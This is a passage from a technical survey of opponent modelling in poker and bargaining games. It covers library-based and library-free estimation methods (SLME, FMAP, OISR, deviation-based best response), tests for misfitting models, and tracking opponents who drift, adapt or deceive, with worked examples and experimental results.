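Statisticians have used a similar idea, called stacking, for decades. Yao and colleagues predict each observation using models fitted to all the others, then choose the weights that make the combined predictions best overall. Library profiles are fixed in advance, so leaving out an observation doesn't change their predictions. Stacking whole plays is therefore the same calculation as SLME if predictions are scored by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. *Stacking-Based Weighting for Large Language Bayes in M-Open Settings* (2026) makes the same replacement in a method that averages statistical models generated by a language model.

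### How could an agent notice that nothing fits?

The posterior cannot show that every profile is wrong, because it measures only how likely the profiles are relative to one another (Albrecht and Ramamoorthy, 2019, *Are You Doing What I Think You Are Doing?*). In Ganzfried's first example, (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) has over 97% of the posterior weight after ten typical throws.

An obvious check is to compare the best profile's likelihood with what that profile would normally produce. If the opponent really played (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the average log-likelihood over 100 throws would be about −1.03, with a standard error of 0.036. If the opponent instead throws 80 rocks, 10 papers and 10 scissors, the average is −0.84, more than five standard errors too high. It is too high because the opponent keeps making the throw that is most likely under the profile, so a modeller who only checked for low likelihoods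 would see an excellent fit.

The check can also fail completely. A profile that throws rock, paper and scissors with equal probability gives every sequence of 100 throws the same likelihood, (1/3)¹⁰⁰, so the check would not flag even 100 rocks in a row.

Albrecht and Ramamoorthy's test therefore combines several scores. Each time the opponent acts, the algorithm also draws an action from the profile, given the same history, which builds up a simulated record next to the real one. It scores both records and takes the difference. A further set of simulated records, 50 in most of the experiments, shows how large a difference chance alone would produce. If the real difference would be very unusual, with a p-value below 0.01, the algorithm rejects the profile. The three scores are:

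- the probability of each observed action, relative to the profile's most probable action
- how close that probability is to the probability of a typical action drawn from the profile
- how well the overall frequencies of the actions match the profile's average predictions

Only the third score would catch the 100 rocks, but it misses other errors. The first experiments used players whose action probabilities were drawn at random for every step, over 10,000 steps. The third score alone was very poor at rejecting wrong hypotheses, because the random probabilities average out to the same frequencies in the long run. Most combinations that included the first score were right nearly 100% of the time, even with 20 possible actions.

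The results were worse for players who reacted to the other side's actions. The test generally accepted correct hypotheses but failed to reject many wrong ones. It is passive, so it can detect errors only in the parts of a strategy that the modeller's own play brings out. When the modeller acted at random, the test rejected considerably more wrong hypotheses, though it still missed many when the players were neural networks.

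### Checking after every play

A modeller will want to repeat the test as the match goes on, and this causes another problem. An ordinary test with a 5% false-alarm rate has that rate only if the modeller performs it once. Checking after every play gives chance many more opportunities to produce a false alarm. Lindon and Malek (2020), in *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data*, developed a test that avoids this. It compares a fixed set of frequencies with the alternative that the frequencies could be anything. For r rocks, p papers and s scissors in n throws, and a uniform prior over the alternatives, the odds against the profile are

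[2 × r! × p! × s! / (n + 2)!] / [q(rock)ʳ × q(paper)ᵖ × q(scissors)ˢ].

The top line is the average likelihood of the record over all possible frequencies, and the bottom line is its likelihood under the profile. If the modeller rejects the profile as soon as the odds reach 20, the chance of ever rejecting a correct profile is at most 1/20, however often they check. The next table shows the test applied to the profile (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), assuming the opponent's throws occur in exactly the true proportions.

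| Throws | Rocks, papers, scissors | Odds against the profile |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8, 1, 1 | 0.7 |
| 20 | 16, 2, 2 | 2.7 |
| 30 | 24, 3, 3 | 13 |
| 40 | 32, 4, 4 | 71 |
| 50 | 40, 5, 5 | 412 |

The modeller would reject the profile between the 30th and 40th throws. In the long run, the logarithm of the odds grows at a rate equal to the Kullback-Leibler divergence, so a nearly correct profile takes longer to reject. In Ganzfried's second example, rejecting (0.2, 0.4, 0.4) would take about 150 throws.

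The same formula can test the whole library. The profile's likelihood is the denominator, so the odds are lowest against the mixture with the highest likelihood, which is the one SLME finds. If the odds against that mixture reach 20, the odds against every other mixture are at least 20, and the modeller can conclude that the opponent is not representable. In the table above, the best mixture is the profile (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), so 40 throws are enough to reject the entire library.

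In poker, the modeller has to apply the test to something with a fixed probability, such as how often the opponent calls when the modeller bets with the king. The opponent in the earlier example calls 30% of these bets. After 100 bets, the posterior favours the loose profile over the equilibrium profile by 26 to 1. The loose profile predicts 40% calls, but the odds against it are still only about even. They reach 20 to 1 after about 260 bets with the king, which is more than many matches would provide. In a short match, the modeller can therefore become confident in a wrong profile without seeing enough bets to reject it.

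Albrecht and Ramamoorthy suggest that an agent that keeps rejecting its hypothesis could build a new one or fall back on a default such as a maximin strategy, which maximises the worst-case payoff. In a two-player zero-sum game, a maximin strategy is an equilibrium strategy. Falling back is not always wise, though, because the test measures how badly a profile predicts the opponent's actions, which may have little to do with how much the agent loses by replying to that profile. In Ganzfried's first example, a modeller who switched to equilibrium play after 40 throws would go from winning 0.7 per throw to winning nothing.

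## Can a strategy be estimated without any profiles?

A modeller whose library of profiles doesn't fit the opponent can fall back on equilibrium play, but that gives up most of what could be won from a weak opponent. The alternative is to estimate the opponent's strategy directly from the record of play. The record is incomplete, because some situations never arise and in others the cards stay hidden, so the modeller has to fill the gaps from another source. Deviation-based best response uses an equilibrium strategy, while two newer methods use a generic prior that contains no information about good play.

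### Starting from equilibrium

Ganzfried and Sandholm designed deviation-based best response for opponents about whom the modeller knows nothing in advance. The program computes an approximate equilibrium before the match, and counts the opponent's actions after each public history, meaning each combination of betting and shared cards. It then builds its model from the first decision of the hand to the last, repeating three steps at each public history:

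1. Estimate how often the opponent takes each action, using the smoothing formula given earlier with the equilibrium as the prior.
2. Calculate how likely the opponent is to hold each group of similar hands, given the model of their earlier actions.
3. Change the equilibrium strategy just enough to produce the estimated frequencies.

Finally, the program computes a best response to the finished model.

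Suppose an equilibrium player raises 50% of the time when first to act, and this opponent raises only 30% of the time. The opponent could be raising with any 30% of hands, but Ganzfried and Sandholm consider it a safe guess that these are the best 30%. The program therefore starts with the equilibrium player's raising hands and removes the weakest until 30% of all hands remain. They wanted the least exploitable strategy that fits the observations, but computing it could take weeks, so they settled for a strategy close to equilibrium.

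"Close" can be defined in several ways. Divide the hands into ten equally likely groups, and suppose the equilibrium always raises with the best five and never with the rest, while the opponent raises only 30% of the time. The researchers' own algorithm, weight-shifting, produces a strategy that always raises with the best three groups and never with the other seven. Another version minimises the sum of the squared changes, which spreads the reduction evenly, so the strategy raises 60% of the time with each of the best five groups. A third version minimises the sum of the absolute changes. Both of these solutions, and many others, are equally good by that measure, and the program uses whichever one its solver finds first.

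After a raise, weight-shifting puts the opponent's hand in one of the best three groups, while the squared version allows any of the best five. Step 2 uses the model of earlier actions, so this difference also affects the hands the program infers from actions in later betting rounds.

Weight-shifting can identify a maniac in Kuhn poker without a maniac profile in a library. The stranger in the first section bet after 61 of 90 checks. Adding five imaginary observations from the equilibrium strategy gives an estimated betting frequency of 67%, compared with 44% at equilibrium. To reach 67%, the algorithm raises betting probabilities, starting with the cards that the equilibrium bets most often. The equilibrium already bets the king every time, so the algorithm raises the jack's betting probability from 33% to almost 100%. The stranger also called 58 of 90 bets, so the algorithm raises the queen's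 calling probability from 33% to 90% in the same way. The estimated strategy is very close to the maniac's row in the library.

The method works here because the maniac's mistakes are exaggerations of equilibrium play. It fails against the backward bettor described earlier, who bets every jack and one king in five. This opponent bets 40% of the time overall, slightly less than an equilibrium player, so the algorithm reduces the jack's betting probability from one third to one fifth and leaves the king's at 100%, which is the honest bettor's strategy. A first player who replies to this model will fold queens to the backward bettor and give up 2.33 chips on average each time. More hands would not help, because the algorithm does not use the cards revealed at showdowns. Ganzfried and Sandholm suggest using them in future work.

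### Results in limit hold'em

Ganzfried and Sandholm tested the method in two-player limit Texas hold'em. Each match had two halves of 3,000 hands. For the second half, the players switched seats and played the same cards again with no memory of the first. In each half, the program spent the first 1,000 hands playing GS5, a near-equilibrium strategy that the researchers had entered in the 2009 AAAI computer poker competition. It then switched to a best response to its model of the opponent, updating both every 50 hands. GS5 was too large for these updates, so the program built its models from a coarser equilibrium strategy that it could adjust in a few seconds.

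Four of the seven opponents followed trivial rules. The other three were entrants in the 2008 and 2009 competitions, chosen because they had done worst. The table shows winnings in small bets per hand.

| Opponent | GS5 alone | Weight-shifting | Absolute changes | Squared changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.854 | 1.769 | 2.164 | 2.287 |
| AlwaysFold | 0.646 | 0.719 | 0.717 | 0.716 |
| AlwaysCall | 0.582 | 0.930 | 0.935 | 0.931 |
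| AlwaysRaise | 0.791 | 1.391 | 0.878 | 1.143 |
| GUS2 | 0.636 | 0.807 | 0.609 | 0.721 |
| Dr. Sahbak | 0.665 | 1.156 | 1.153 | 1.027 |
| Tommybot | 0.552 | 1.054 | not tested | not tested |

Weight-shifting beat every opponent by more than GS5 did, with standard errors of at most 0.044. These results understate the benefit of modelling because they include the 1,000 hands that the program played using GS5. If GS5 won its usual 0.665 per hand from Dr. Sahbak in those hands, the program must have won about 1.40 per hand afterwards.

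The small gain against AlwaysFold is close to the maximum. An opponent who folds every hand loses only the forced opening bet, which is half a small bet in one seat and a whole small bet in the other, an average of 0.75 per hand. A program that plays GS5 for the first third of the match can therefore win about 0.715 overall.

None of the three versions was best against every opponent. Weight-shifting did worst against Random, probably because it assumes that players raise with their best hands, whereas Random raises just as often with its worst. It did best against AlwaysRaise and GUS2. Ganzfried and Sandholm prefer it partly for these results and partly because it is faster. They also warn that strong opponents could exploit the program, which they did not test, and suggest exploiting an opponent only while the win rate stays above some threshold.

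The equilibrium strategy is also a poor guide to situations that it rarely reaches. The program's win rate against both AlwaysRaise and GUS2 fell for several hundred hands after it began exploiting them, then started to rise. The expensive bluff in hand 1,006 against AlwaysRaise, mentioned earlier, is an example. Judging from the record, the program had correctly estimated that AlwaysRaise could hold many weak hands after the heavy betting of the first three rounds. But it still relied on the equilibrium strategy, which folds weak hands to a raise on the river, to predict how AlwaysRaise would respond to one. It therefore predicted that the opponent would usually fold, and its correct estimate of the weak hands made the bluff look more profitable.

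### Estimating the whole strategy at once

Ganzfried later developed a method that does use showdowns, called FMAP ("full max a posteriori"). It searches all possible strategies for the single most probable one given the prior and the whole record, whereas the MAP response described earlier picks the most probable strategy from a sampled list.

The search is manageable because FMAP works with sequences of actions instead of separate decisions. The weight of a sequence is the product of the opponent's probabilities for the actions in it. For example, if an opponent who acts first in Kuhn poker checks the king 40% of the time and then calls 90% of bets, the sequence "check, then call" has a weight of 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, and "check, then fold" has a weight of 0.04. These two weights must add up to the weight of checking, 0.40, and a similar equation holds at each of the opponent's information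 sets.

Let y(r) be the weight of sequence r, and α(r) its prior parameter, as in a Dirichlet distribution. FMAP chooses the weights that maximise

Σᵣ (α(r) − 1) ln y(r) + Σₜ ln[Σᵣ q(r, t) y(r)].

The first part comes from the prior. The second adds up the log-likelihoods of all the hands played. Its inner sum covers the sequences the opponent might have followed in hand t, and q(r, t) is the probability of the deal needed for that sequence, scaled so that the values for each hand sum to 1. If the hand ends in a showdown, only one sequence is possible.

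If every α(r) is at least 1, this objective is concave, so any local maximum is also a global maximum. This is because each inner sum is linear in the weights, the logarithm of a linear function is concave, and a sum of concave functions is concave. FMAP can therefore move step by step towards the maximum, correcting the weights after each step so that the equations still hold. If it used action probabilities instead of weights, the inner sums would contain products of unknowns and this argument would fail. Such products also appear when there is more than one opponent, so concavity is no longer guaranteed.

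Take the opponent in the third section, who faced ten bets from a king, folded seven times and called three times with the queen. Let c and j be the probabilities of calling with the queen and the jack, and set every α(r) to 2. The part of the objective that depends on c and j is, apart from a constant,

ln c + ln(1 − c) + ln j + ln(1 − j) + 3 ln c + 7 ln[(1 − c) + (1 − j)].

The maximum is at c = 53% and j = 15%. No sensible player calls with the jack. Every profile in the library had this built in, but FMAP has to learn it from the record. If the opponent called 30 of 100 bets, always with the queen, the estimates would be c = 59% and j = 2%. Bayesian matching would have given nearly all the weight to the loose profile, which calls with 80% of queens.

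Ganzfried and Sun proved that the best reply to an opponent whose strategy is uncertain is a best response to the mean of the posterior. FMAP instead finds the mode, which is the most probable strategy. If a modeller starts with the same prior and sees three calls with the queen and no folds, the mode is a calling rate of 4/5 and the mean is 5/7. The difference shrinks as the modeller sees more actions. Ganzfried would prefer to use the mean, but computing it is intractable in this setting.

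### What does FMAP need in order to be right?

FMAP is meant to be consistent, meaning that its model approaches any static opponent's true strategy. In the October 2026 version of Ganzfried's paper, this is conditional on identifiability and persistent excitation. Identifiability means that different opponent strategies produce different patterns of observations. Persistent excitation means that the modeller's own play keeps producing the observations needed to tell the strategies apart. An earlier version used the term "visitation" instead, but reaching every information set is not enough.

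The queen game, in which the opponent bets $10 or $1 with a king or a jack, shows why. Suppose the rules reveal the opponent's card after a call, but the modeller always folds. Play reaches both of the opponent's information sets repeatedly, but the modeller learns only how often the opponent bets $10 overall, not which card the opponent bets it with. Playing a best response to the current model doesn't guarantee the necessary data either, because that response may be to fold.

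Ganzfried tested FMAP in the two-player Kuhn poker experiment described earlier. FMAP overtook the three sampling methods within the first hundred hands. By the end it was winning 0.573 chips per hand, compared with 0.557 for the Bayesian best response and 0.576 for a best response to the true strategy, which involves no modelling error. The test favoured FMAP, because the opponents were drawn from its own prior and the sampling methods had only ten strategies each.

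### Leaving out what could not have happened

FMAP estimates a weight for every sequence in the game, including the many that could not have occurred in any recorded hand. Observation-Induced Strategy Reconstruction (OISR), which Nguyen and colleagues introduced in December 2026, leaves those sequences out.

For each distinct observation in the record, OISR lists the complete histories that could have produced it. Suppose the modeller acts first in Leduc hold'em and holds a king. Both players check, the shared card is a queen, the modeller bets and the opponent folds. The opponent could have held either of two jacks, the other queen or the other king. The two jacks count as different cards in the game's 468 information sets per player, so there are four possible histories. The opponent makes two decisions in each, so the hand provides evidence about eight information sets and none about the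 other 460.

OISR estimates action probabilities only at the information sets that appear in at least one such history. Everywhere else it uses the prior's most probable strategy, which chooses every action equally often. Maximising over the whole game would give the same values at the omitted information sets, because action probabilities there don't affect the likelihood of the record.

The estimation itself uses expectation-maximisation, as SLME does, but what it fills in is the opponent's hidden sequence of actions and cards, not a profile. The expectation step divides each recorded play among the possible histories in proportion to their probability under the current model. The maximisation step then applies the smoothing formula to these fractional counts:

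probability of an action = (expected count + imaginary count) / (total of both over all actions).

In the example of the ten bets from a king, the three calls need no dividing because the opponent showed a queen each time. The seven folds could have come from the queen or the jack. With one imaginary observation of each action, and 50% as the starting estimate for both cards, the calculation goes as follows:

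| Iteration | Folds assigned to the queen | Folds assigned to the jack | Calls with the queen | Calls with the jack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 3.50 | 3.50 | 47% | 18% |
| 2 | 2.75 | 4.25 | 52% | 16% |
| 3 | 2.56 | 4.44 | 53% | 16% |
| Limit | 2.48 | 4.52 | 53% | 15% |

In the first iteration, the queen's calling probability is (3 + 1)/(3 + 3.5 + 2), or 47%. The iterations converge to FMAP's answer because the two methods maximise the same objective in this case.

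Nguyen and colleagues prove that no iteration can make the objective worse, and that the process converges to the maximum if the prior is coherent. A prior is coherent if the imaginary count for each action is at least as large as the total imaginary count at all the opponent's possible next decisions. For example, if an opponent who acts first in Kuhn poker has one imaginary call and one imaginary fold after a check, the prior must include at least two imaginary checks. OISR gives betting the same count as checking, so its default remains 50% for each. Under FMAP's objective with α(r) = 2 for every sequence, the most probable strategy before any data is instead to check 75% of the time with each card. This difference did not affect Ganzfried's experiment, where the opponent acted second.

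OISR's default can cause the same kind of mistake as the equilibrium strategy did in hand 1,006. The ten bets from a king give no information about how the opponent plays the king, so the opponent's calling rate with a king stays at the default of one half. A modeller who then draws the jack would predict a call 52% of the time and expect a bluff to lose 0.55 chips, which is better than the one chip lost by checking. If the opponent really calls with every king and 60% of queens, the bluff loses 1.40 chips on average. The mistake would not last long, because such bluffs show how the opponent responds with a king.

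With sufficient exploration, OISR's predictions of everything the modeller can observe approach the truth for any static opponent. This is a weaker goal than Ganzfried's, because OISR does not have to distinguish between observationally equivalent strategies. As explained earlier, confusing them does the modeller no harm when it sees the payoffs. OISR's guarantee can therefore cover bargaining games such as Deal or No Deal, where the opponent's valuation stays private and the true strategy cannot be identified.

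### Five methods compared

Nguyen and colleagues compared OISR and SLME with FMAP, Bayesian best response and MS-EM. MS-EM, from earlier work by Richard Mealing and Jonathan Shapiro, also uses expectation-maximisation but processes each play only once. SLME and Bayesian best response used the same library, while the other three methods had none.

The games were Leduc hold'em and two sizes of Deal or No Deal, a bargaining game in which the players make up to three alternating proposals and get nothing if they fail to agree. The larger version has two items in each category instead of one, and the player who moves second has 59,130 information sets. The library held 48 strategies for Leduc hold'em and 60 for each bargaining game.

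The opponents were static and of three kinds. Library members used one of the stored strategies. Mixtures chose at random before each play from a fixed subset of up to 32 stored strategies. Outsiders had random action probabilities at every information set, and the researchers verified that no mixture of library strategies was observationally equivalent to any of them. Each method faced ten opponents of each kind in each seat.

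To compare games with different stakes, the researchers used normalised regret:

average regret of the model / average regret of a uniform model.

The uniform model assumes that the opponent chooses every action with equal probability. A score of 0 means the replies were perfect, and 1 means they were no better than replies to the uniform model. In Kuhn poker, for example, a best response to the maniac wins 1/6 of a chip per hand, while a best response to the uniform model loses 1/3 against the maniac, a regret of 1/2. An equilibrium player loses 1/18, a regret of 2/9, so its score would be 2/9 divided by 1/2, or 0.44.

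In the first experiment, the modeller acted at random and all five methods received the same records. Each record was between 0.01 and 100 times as long as the opponent's number of information sets, or 5 to 46,800 hands in Leduc hold'em. The table shows the record length, as a multiple of the number of information sets, at which four of the methods had a normalised regret below 0.07.

| Method | Library members | Mixtures | Outsiders |
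|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian best response | 0.01 | never | never |
| SLME | 0.1 or less | 0.1 or less | never |
| OISR | 10 or 100 | 10 or 100 | 100 or less |
| FMAP | 10 or 100 | 10 or 100 | 100 or less |

A good library therefore greatly reduces the amount of data needed. In Leduc hold'em, SLME needed at most 47 hands to reach a level that took OISR and FMAP thousands or tens of thousands. MS-EM never reached that level against library members or mixtures. Bayesian best response was faster than SLME against library members, but its regret against mixtures stayed between 0.07 and 0.15, however long the record was. SLME's regret was below 0.01 against both library members and mixtures when the number of plays equalled the number of information sets.

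The two library methods did about as well as the uniform model or worse against outsiders, at every record length. With the longest records, OISR scored between 0.021 and 0.058 across the three games. FMAP scored 0.040 in Leduc hold'em, slightly better than OISR's 0.058. The two were almost equal in the smaller bargaining game, where FMAP scored 0.022 and OISR 0.021.

The outsiders were unusual opponents, though, because the researchers drew their action probabilities uniformly at random. On average, the outsiders chose each action equally often. By Ganzfried and Sun's result, the best reply to such an opponent before seeing any data is a best response to the uniform model. The uniform model, which is OISR's default, was therefore the best starting guess. A person who fits no profile would still usually raise with good hands and fold bad ones, so a library of sensible strategies might predict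 that person better than it predicted these random players.

Even with a suitable starting point, the amount of data needed is a serious obstacle. A match of 200 or 300 hands against a person provides less than one hand per information set in Leduc hold'em. Limit Texas hold'em has roughly 3 × 10¹⁴ information sets, so the number of hands in any match would be a negligible fraction of that. Deviation-based best response works in that game because it groups similar hands together and takes the differences between them from the equilibrium strategy.

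### How long do the calculations take?

FMAP did not scale to large problems in Nguyen and colleagues' implementation, although Ganzfried had expected it to. Fitting the longest records in the smaller bargaining game took 9.3 hours on average when the modeller moved first. In the larger game, where FMAP has to estimate the weights of up to 1.66 million sequences, some fits had not finished after six days, and the researchers left it out of that comparison.

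Averaged over Leduc hold'em and the smaller bargaining game, OISR was 269 times faster than FMAP when the modeller moved first and 32 times faster when it moved second. The advantage was much smaller in Leduc hold'em, where OISR was 7 and 5 times faster for the longest records. All 900 OISR fits reached the required precision, but only 269 of the 600 FMAP fits did, so a better implementation of FMAP might narrow the gap.

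OISR saves the most work when the record is short. It had to consider about 1% of the opponent's sequences with the shortest records and more than 80% with the longest. In the larger bargaining game, it needed far less memory than MS-EM with the shortest records but more with the longest. SLME was slower than OISR on long records in both bargaining games. In the larger game, when the modeller moved first, SLME took 19.9 hours on the longest records, while OISR took 18 minutes.

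The strength of OISR's prior also affects its regret. With the longest records, its normalised regret in Leduc hold'em, averaged over all three kinds of opponents, was 0.039 at the standard setting and about 0.020 when the imaginary counts were at least 100 times smaller. After only five hands, it was close to 1 at every setting.

### Learning while playing

In the second experiment, each method had to collect its own data. The modeller played 4,680 hands of Leduc hold'em against each opponent, starting with random play. After every hand, it updated its model and chose a best response for the next.

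Against library members and mixtures, SLME's normalised regret fell below 0.01 within 110 hands. Against outsiders, normalised regret averaged 0.49 for OISR and 0.54 for FMAP over the whole match. MS-EM and the two library methods averaged between 1.6 and 3.9, so a modeller using them would have done better to ignore the record and keep replying to the uniform model.

The guarantees for OISR and SLME require sufficient exploration, which best responses may not provide. Nguyen and colleagues therefore also tested a version of OISR in which the modeller played randomly with 10% probability at each of its decisions. The random play satisfies the exploration requirement, but it raised the average regret against outsiders from 0.49 to 1.4.

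The score includes the losses from random actions, which continue however good the model becomes. In Leduc hold'em, a random action may mean folding a pair or raising with a hopeless hand. Over 4,680 hands, any improvement in the model did not make up for these losses. A modeller could explore less as the match goes on, or choose only informative actions that lose little, but the researchers leave the question of how to balance information against payoff to future work.

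## What if the opponent changes, or sets a trap?

The guarantees for SLME, OISR and FMAP all assume a static opponent, whose early hands are as informative as the latest ones, but few people play that way. *Particle Filtering for Dynamic Agent Modelling in Simplified Poker* (Bard and Bowling, 2007) describes "switching gears", a common tactic among expert poker players in which they establish one style and then change it drastically.

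An opponent's play can drift, which means it changes for reasons unrelated to the modeller, such as tiredness. An opponent may also adapt by reacting to how the modeller plays, or deceive by playing a false pattern for the modeller to learn. Drift is the easiest of the three to handle, because the modeller only has to notice the change and stop relying on old data.

### How long does the old record linger?

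Suppose the modeller has a worthless hand and can either give up at no cost or bluff. A bluff wins one chip if the opponent folds and loses one if they call, so bluffing is profitable on average when the opponent calls less than half the time. The opponent calls 20% of the first 200 bluffs and 80% of all later ones.

The modeller might estimate the calling rate with a plain average of all plays, an average of the last 30 plays, or a discounted count. For the discounted count, the modeller multiplies all the old counts by 0.95 before adding each new observation, so that an observation loses half its weight after about 14 plays. If calls arrive in exactly the true proportions, the estimates m plays after the change are:

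- plain average: (40 + 0.8m)/(200 + m)
- 30-play window: (6 + 0.6m)/30, up to m = 30
- discounted count: 0.8 − 0.6 × 0.95ᵐ

| Method | Plays needed to pass 50% | Estimate after 30 plays | Chips lost before passing 50% | Standard error before the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 201 | 28% | 121 | 2.8 points |
| 30-play window | 16 | 80% | 10 | 7.3 points |
| Discounted count | 14 | 67% | 8 | 6.4 points |

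A modeller using the plain average loses everything it won with the first 200 bluffs. The average adjusts more slowly when the old record is longer. After 2,000 plays at 20%, it would take another 2,000 for the average to pass 50%.

The other two methods are noisier while the opponent's strategy stays the same. The discounted count never becomes more accurate than an average of 39 plays, however long the match lasts. This noise doesn't matter much against someone who calls 20% of the time, because 50% is several standard errors away. Against someone who calls 40% of the time, either method gives an estimate above 50% in about a tenth of plays. The modeller then passes up a bluff worth 0.2 chips, which costs about 0.02 chips per play on average.

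Only plays that provide the relevant evidence count toward the fourteen. With Hoehn's most informative equilibrium strategy for Kuhn poker, certain evidence about how the opponent plays the queen appears in only one hand in 24, so fourteen such observations would take about 336 hands.

### Looking for the moment of change

With change detection, the modeller keeps the full record until there is evidence that the opponent has changed. A standard method is the cumulative sum test, or CUSUM. In the example, a call is four times as likely at the new rate as at the old one, and a fold is four times as likely at the old rate. The modeller therefore adds one point to a running score after each call and subtracts one after each fold, without letting the score go below zero. If the score reaches a chosen threshold, the modeller discards the old counts and starts again. Starting from a score of zero,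 the average waiting times are:

| Threshold | Plays to detect the change | Plays before a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 560 |
| 5 | 8 | 2,265 |
| 6 | 9 | 9,090 |

This is faster and more reliable than a window, but only because the modeller knew which two rates to compare. If the opponent had moved to 40% instead of 80%, a test with a threshold of 6 would take 126 plays on average to detect the change. When the new rate is unknown, the modeller can use a test such as Lindon and Malek's to compare the recent record with the old estimate, but detection takes longer.

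Like a plain average, a library of profiles can adapt slowly when the opponent changes. Suppose it contains a 20% caller and an 80% caller. After 200 plays with 40 calls, the odds in favour of the 20% caller are 4¹²⁰ to 1. If the opponent then starts calling 80% of the time, it takes about 200 more plays to undo those odds. The modeller can speed this up by assuming a 1% chance before each play that the opponent has changed profile. The 80% caller then always starts the next play with a weight of at least 1%, and three calls in a row after a run of folds raise its weight to 52%. A real 20% caller also makes three calls in a row about once every 155 plays, but the next fold or two would correct the mistake.

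Bayesian policy reuse, a method from reinforcement learning, uses a library of opponent types and a set of replies prepared in advance. For each combination of type and reply, the agent stores how likely each payoff is. After every hand, it uses the payoff it received to update its beliefs about the opponent's type by Bayes' rule, then chooses the reply with the highest expected payoff.

Suppose the types are the nit and the maniac from the Kuhn poker library, and the first player is using a best response to the nit, which bluffs with every jack, bets every king, and checks the queen and folds it to a bet. The probabilities of each payoff are:

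| First player's payoff | Against the nit | Against the maniac |
|---|---|---|
| +2 | 0 | 1/6 |
| +1 | 4/6 | 1/6 |
| −1 | 1/6 | 2/6 |
| −2 | 1/6 | 2/6 |

A loss is twice as likely against a maniac as against a nit, so each one halves the odds that the opponent is a nit. If the agent starts out 90% sure that it faces a nit, three losses in a row reduce this to 53%. The agent's current reply wins 1/6 of a chip per hand from a nit and loses 1/2 to a maniac, while the best response to a maniac wins 1/6 from a maniac and loses 1/6 to a nit. The current reply is better only while the probability of a nit is above two thirds, so the agent changes its reply after the third loss.

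The original method assumes that the opponent's type stays the same throughout play. Versions for changing opponents keep every type's probability above some minimum, and some also add a new type when the payoffs are unlikely under all the existing ones. Payoffs are easy to record, but they contain less information than the full record of bets and cards.

### Tracking a moving strategy

Bard and Bowling did without a library. Their program played first in Kuhn poker and tracked the opponent's probabilities of calling with the queen and bluffing with the jack, using a particle filter. Each particle is one guess at the pair of probabilities. After every hand, the program

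1. moves each particle at random, according to an assumption about how opponents change;
2. weights each particle by the likelihood of the hand;
3. draws a new set of particles in proportion to the weights.

It then plays a best response to the average of the particles.

The researchers first tested the particle filter on the six static opponents that Hoehn and colleagues had used, in matches of 200 hands. Unlike Hoehn's program, it never stopped learning. For comparison, equilibrium play loses 11.1 chips per match.

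| Opponent calls with queen | Opponent bluffs with jack | Particle filter | Hoehn's program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 29% | +4.3 | −9.0 |
| 75% | 80% | +18.7 | +9.0 |
| 67% | 40% | −2.7 | −9.0 |
| 17% | 20% | +2.5 | +3.0 |
| 25% | 17% | −1.3 | −2.5 |
| 25% | 67% | +10.6 | +16.0 |

The main experiment used nine opponents, eight of which changed during play. After each hand, four had a fixed chance (0.2%, 1%, 5% or 10%) of switching to a completely random strategy. Another four drifted, adding a small random change to both probabilities after each hand, with a standard deviation between 0.005 and 0.1. The ninth was static. Bard and Bowling played 5,000 matches of 1,000 hands for each combination of opponent and program.

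Equilibrium play loses about 56 chips in such a match. The program would break even by ignoring the record and playing a best response to a random opponent, so zero is a better standard. When the program knew exactly how the opponent changed, it made a profit against all nine opponents. Its worst result in the experiment was a loss of almost 22 chips, when it wrongly assumed a static opponent and faced the one who switched after 5% of hands. Against these opponents, the program therefore did better than equilibrium play even when its assumption about change was badly wrong.

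The program could also learn how often the opponent switched, or how fast it drifted, along with the strategy itself, by giving each particle its own estimate of the rate of change. On average, this worked slightly better than the best fixed assumption. When the program looked for drift in an opponent who switched, or the reverse, the loss was never more than nine chips per match.

Assuming small changes in the opponent's strategy sometimes helped even when the opponent was static. The researchers attribute this to the limited number of particles. Without the assumed changes, repeated resampling copies the same few guesses at the strategy, all of which may be slightly wrong.

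None of these opponents reacted to the program's play. Bard and Bowling acknowledge that strong human players don't change their strategies at random or ignore recent play.

### Patterns over time

Discounting and change detection both rely on the strategy staying stable for at least a short while, so they miss an opponent who changes according to a rule. An opponent who alternates between calling and folding calls 50% of the time over any long period, even though each action determines the next. A sequence predictor finds such patterns by counting how often each action follows a given sequence of recent events. If it kept separate counts for actions after a call and after a fold, it would soon predict this opponent perfectly.

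In poker, hidden cards leave gaps in the record that a sequence predictor needs. *Opponent Modeling by Expectation-Maximization and Sequence Prediction in Simplified Poker* (Mealing and Shapiro, 2017) fills these gaps by using expectation-maximisation to infer the hidden cards, as in OISR. A sequence predictor then uses the completed record to predict the opponent's actions, without assuming that the opponent's strategy is stationary. The agent plays simulated games against this model to improve its own strategy. The method uses no knowledge of poker beyond the rules. In simplified poker games, it increased the average payoff per game of leading no-regret algorithms, which adjust their play according to how well each choice would have done in the past.

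A sequence predictor splits its data among the possible histories, so it has less for each prediction, as Loki would have had with finer contexts. If the opponent can fold, call or raise, there are nine possible histories of two actions and 243 of five. A longer memory therefore lets the predictor find longer patterns but makes it learn more slowly.

### Opponents who react

An adaptive opponent creates a different difficulty, because exploiting its behaviour changes that behaviour. A first player who has identified a nit will start bluffing with every jack. The nit sees more bluffs at showdowns and starts calling with the queen, so the record that justified the bluffs, though accurate at the time, is now out of date.

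Trying out several replies and keeping the best one doesn't solve this. *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies* (2022) points out that methods with guarantees against adaptive players generally assume a fixed limit on how long each trial needs to be. Some reasonable learners have no such limit, including fictitious play, in which a player best-responds to the plain average of the other side's past actions. As in the bluffing example, this average takes longer to respond to a change as the record grows. If a modeller tests each new reply for 100 hands, a fictitious player will react within the trial early in the match but not later. The modeller will then credit the reply with winnings that would disappear if the modeller kept using it.

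### Getting taught and exploited

A deceptive opponent exploits this delay by teaching the modeller a false pattern, waiting for the modeller to act on it, and then playing the best response to the modeller's new strategy. Sandholm (2007) named this the "get taught and exploited" problem in *Perspectives on multiagent learning*.

Suppose the deceiver plays second in Kuhn poker and begins as a nit. Once the modeller bluffs with every jack and folds every queen to a bet, the deceiver switches to playing as a maniac, which wins half a chip per hand. For simplicity, assume that after each hand the modeller sees how the deceiver would have played every card. The modeller estimates the deceiver's calling and bluffing rates with a plain average over all hands and changes its reply when they pass one third, so the deceiver can profit for half as many hands as it spent playing as a nit. The table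 compares three modellers.

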